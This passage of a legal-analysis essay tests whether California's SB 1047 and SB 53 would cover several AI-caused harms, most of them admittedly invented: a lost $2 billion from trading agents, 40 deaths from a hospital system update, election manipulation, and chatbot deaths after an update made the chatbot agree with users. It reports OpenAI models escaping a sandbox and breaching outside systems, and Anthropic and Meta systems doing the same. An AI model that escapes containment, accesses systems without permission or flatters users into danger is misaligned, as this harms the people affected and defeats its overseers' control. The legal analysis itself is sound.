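SB 53 also has a reporting rule, but a state official told lawmakers in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to a model's use of deception, and only when the evaluation aims to elicit that deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI's evaluation aimed to measure hacking skills and that, as far as they know, nobody designed it to produce an attack on a real company. They think the requirement that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet.

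### Two billion dollars and no crime

Items (A) to (C) don't cover the trading losses, since nobody used a weapon, attacked critical infrastructure or did anything that would be a crime. A judge who compared harms by degree alone would start with the $2 billion loss, which is four times SB 1047's threshold and equals about 141 deaths at the department's value.

But it isn't obvious that investors as a group lost $2 billion. Whoever bought shares from the agents at the bottom made money when prices recovered. If those buyers gained $1.7 billion, the net loss was $300 million, which is below the threshold. SB 1047 has no rule on whether to subtract gains. A thief's gains presumably wouldn't have offset a victim's losses, since the item on autonomous crime counts "property loss" and a thief always gains what the victim loses. The gains of lawful buyers are harder to ignore, because those buyers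 are part of the same market and many may be pension funds like the ones that lost money.

Even if the gross loss counted, the state would have to show a harm to "public safety and security". The better view is that investors who lose money in a lawful market are no less safe. A judge could disagree, because purely financial loss is serious enough under the autonomous-crime item, so the answer is only "probably no". The state would have had a much stronger case if the sale had frozen bank payments for a week, so that people couldn't buy food or medicine.

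If the clause requires similarity in kind, it clearly doesn't cover this harm, because every listed harm involves a wrongful act and this one doesn't. A court that ignored this difference would leave the crime requirement in item (C) with very little effect. The harm also clearly falls outside SB 53, because the agents did none of the things on its list and the law doesn't count lost equity value.

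### Forty deaths by accident

The hospital failure is the clause's best case. Item (B) doesn't apply because there was no cyberattack. Item (C) doesn't apply because it requires conduct that would be a crime involving at least gross negligence, and this was an ordinary mistake. (If the model had ignored repeated warnings about the update, item (C) might apply.)

The clause covers the failure if severity is judged by degree alone. Forty deaths come to $568 million, just above the threshold. At the lower value of about $8 million per death, they come to $320 million, which is below it, but a judge wouldn't have to rely on the conversion. Few people would deny that 40 deaths in a week are mass casualties, and the loss of emergency calls is plainly a harm to public safety.

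The evidence could be less clear than the table assumes, because some people die in hospital every week. Suppose these hospitals normally have about 300 deaths a week and had 340 during the failure. A count of that size often varies by about 17 in either direction by chance, so the 40 extra deaths would probably, but not certainly, be due to the failure. Records of unanswered emergency calls would be better evidence.

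The answer is much less certain if the harm also has to be similar in kind. A judge could say that the listed harms are attacks and crimes, and that an accident is neither. The drafting history supports this view, since covering accidents under clause (D) would undo the limits that the legislature added to item (C). Another judge could say that the similarity that matters is in what happened to people, since patients are in the same position whether a hospital system fails because of a bad update or because of hackers. The majority and Justice Baxter disagreed in the same way in *Arias*.

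SB 53 excludes the failure for two reasons. Forty deaths fall short of the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, although 11 serious injuries in addition would meet it. The model's conduct also isn't on the law's list, because the model committed no crime and didn't evade anyone's control. The second reason is more troubling because it would exclude the same failure even if it killed 4,000 people.

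### A stolen election

The operatives directed the campaign themselves and nobody was hurt, so items (A) to (C) don't apply. Under the clause, a judge would have to decide how serious it is for the wrong person to become governor.

Money is a poor guide to the severity of this harm. If a new election cost $200 million, that would be less than half of the threshold, but it would measure the cost of repairing the harm, not the harm itself. An economist could instead survey 10 million voters and ask how much each would pay for an honest election, an approach similar to estimating the value of a statistical life. At $50 each the harm would reach $500 million, and at $5 each it would be $50 million, so a ban on an AI model could depend on which amount voters gave. Surveys of this kind are unreliable even for physical risks. The US Department of Transportation notes that people's answers have not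 consistently risen in proportion to the size of the risk.

A judge who borrowed Justice Blackmun's approach from *Zebley* could compare harms without putting a dollar value on them, and would probably consider a stolen election at least as severe as a long power failure. But the judge would still have to find a harm to "public safety and security", a phrase the bill's findings use for weapons. Some judges would accept that a fraudulent government threatens public security, and others would insist on physical danger. It is unclear which group would be larger.

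Proof would also be difficult because ballots are secret. If the winner's margin was 20,000 votes, the state would have to show that the fake accounts and recordings had caused more than 10,000 people to switch sides. It could argue instead that the deception was a grave harm whether or not it changed the result, but then a failed campaign that nobody noticed might also count.

If the clause covers only harms similar in kind to the listed ones, the election manipulation probably doesn't qualify. It wasn't violent, it damaged no property, and the bill's definition of critical infrastructure doesn't mention elections. Concern about the effect on political speech would give a judge another reason to read the clause narrowly. However, the manipulation was deliberate and wrongful, like the listed harms, and a judge could describe them all as attacks on things the state depends on. SB 53 doesn't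 cover election manipulation, because it isn't on the list of harms there.

### Adding up a hundred separate deaths

The chatbot deaths are the only harm that might already fall within SB 1047's listed items. A chatbot usually talks to people with no one supervising it, and deliberately encouraging someone to die by suicide is a crime in California. So item (C) could cover some of the conversations, if a court were willing to decide what a model "intended". The wrong medical advice would be harder to include, because a person who gave it would have to have been at least grossly negligent. If only 30 of the 100 deaths met the test, a judge would have to decide whether 30 separate deaths in a year are "mass casualties", and many judges would decide they are not.

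The exclusion for publicly accessible information might cover some of the other deaths, since bad medical advice is easy to find online, but it wouldn't cover the encouragement, which isn't really information.

Under clause (D), the answer depends mostly on how the court adds up the deaths. Suppose 60 of the 100 followed an update that made the chatbot agree with almost anything that users told it, and the other 40 had unrelated causes. Three rules would give very different totals:

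| Rule for adding up | Largest total | Value at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation is separate | 1 death | $14 million |
| Deaths with the same cause count together | 60 deaths | $852 million |
| All deaths from the same model count together | 100 deaths | $1.42 billion |

SB 1047 doesn't specify which applies. A developer would point out that the bill banned releases with an unreasonable risk of "a critical harm", which sounds like one event. Item (B) also expressly includes a "series" of cyberattacks, so the drafters knew how to combine separate events but did not do so in clause (D). The state would answer that the bill has no single-incident rule and that clause (D) refers to "harms". Neither grammatical argument is very convincing, since lawyers often treat singular and plural words as interchangeable.

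The department's method supports adding the deaths together, because it counts 100 deaths in 100 places the same as 100 deaths in one place. The method works best for small risks spread over many people, so it fits this case much better than a nerve-gas attack. If the chatbot had 50 million users, each had a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying this way during the year. But "mass casualties" normally suggests many victims at once, and emergency services could handle two deaths a week without noticing anything unusual.

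The same-cause rule seems the most sensible of the three. A developer can look for a particular flaw and fix it, so it is reasonable to hold the developer responsible for all the harm that flaw causes. If all deaths from a model counted together, almost any popular product would eventually reach the threshold, particularly as the bill sets no time limit. Ten deaths a year would add up to 100 in a decade. If each conversation counted separately, a developer could ignore a flaw that killed thousands of people, provided each death resulted from a different conversation.

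The developer might also argue that the chatbot saved lives, perhaps by persuading 150 other people to see a doctor in time. The definition of critical harm makes no allowance for lives saved, just as a surgeon who kills a patient through negligence can't use the patients who survived as a defense. The benefits would be more relevant to whether the risk was "unreasonable", which a court would have to decide separately before it could find the release illegal.

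The chatbot deaths may or may not qualify if the clause considers only the degree of harm. If the harm must also be similar in kind, they probably don't qualify. The deaths were physical harms, and the model itself did something dangerous in each conversation. But they were neither sudden nor concentrated, and many involved nothing that would have been a crime. SB 53 excludes them because they didn't arise from a single incident.

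Scattered harms will cause the same difficulty in other cases. Mission Local reports that AI systems from Anthropic and Meta also entered outside organizations' systems without permission. A court couldn't add those breaches to OpenAI's under SB 1047, which covers harm from "a covered model". If one company's model carried out 50 small attacks, the court would have to choose a rule for adding up the harm, although the word "series" in item (B) would support counting the attacks together if the targets were critical infrastructure.

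### Counting the answers

If judges compare harms by degree alone, the clause certainly adds the hospital failure to SB 1047's list and could add up to four of the five harms in total. If judges also require similarity in kind, the clause could add up to three, but none is certain. Both upper figures assume that item (C) doesn't already cover the chatbot deaths. SB 53 covers none of the five.

Reasonable judges could differ on 7 of the 20 answers. Six are among the 10 answers about the clause, three under each reading, and the seventh is about item (C). None are about SB 53. These proportions are weak evidence about AI harms in general, because four of the five harms were invented to be difficult. A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would be covered by both SB 1047's list and SB 53, without any need for clause (D).

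Most of the doubt comes from two omissions in SB 1047. If the bill had limited critical harms to single events, all three doubtful answers about the chatbot deaths would become "no". If it had also defined "public safety and security" as safety from physical danger, the answers for the trading losses and the election would be "no" under both readings. The only remaining doubt would be whether a hospital accident is the same kind of harm as an attack, but the clause would then add at most that one harm to the list.
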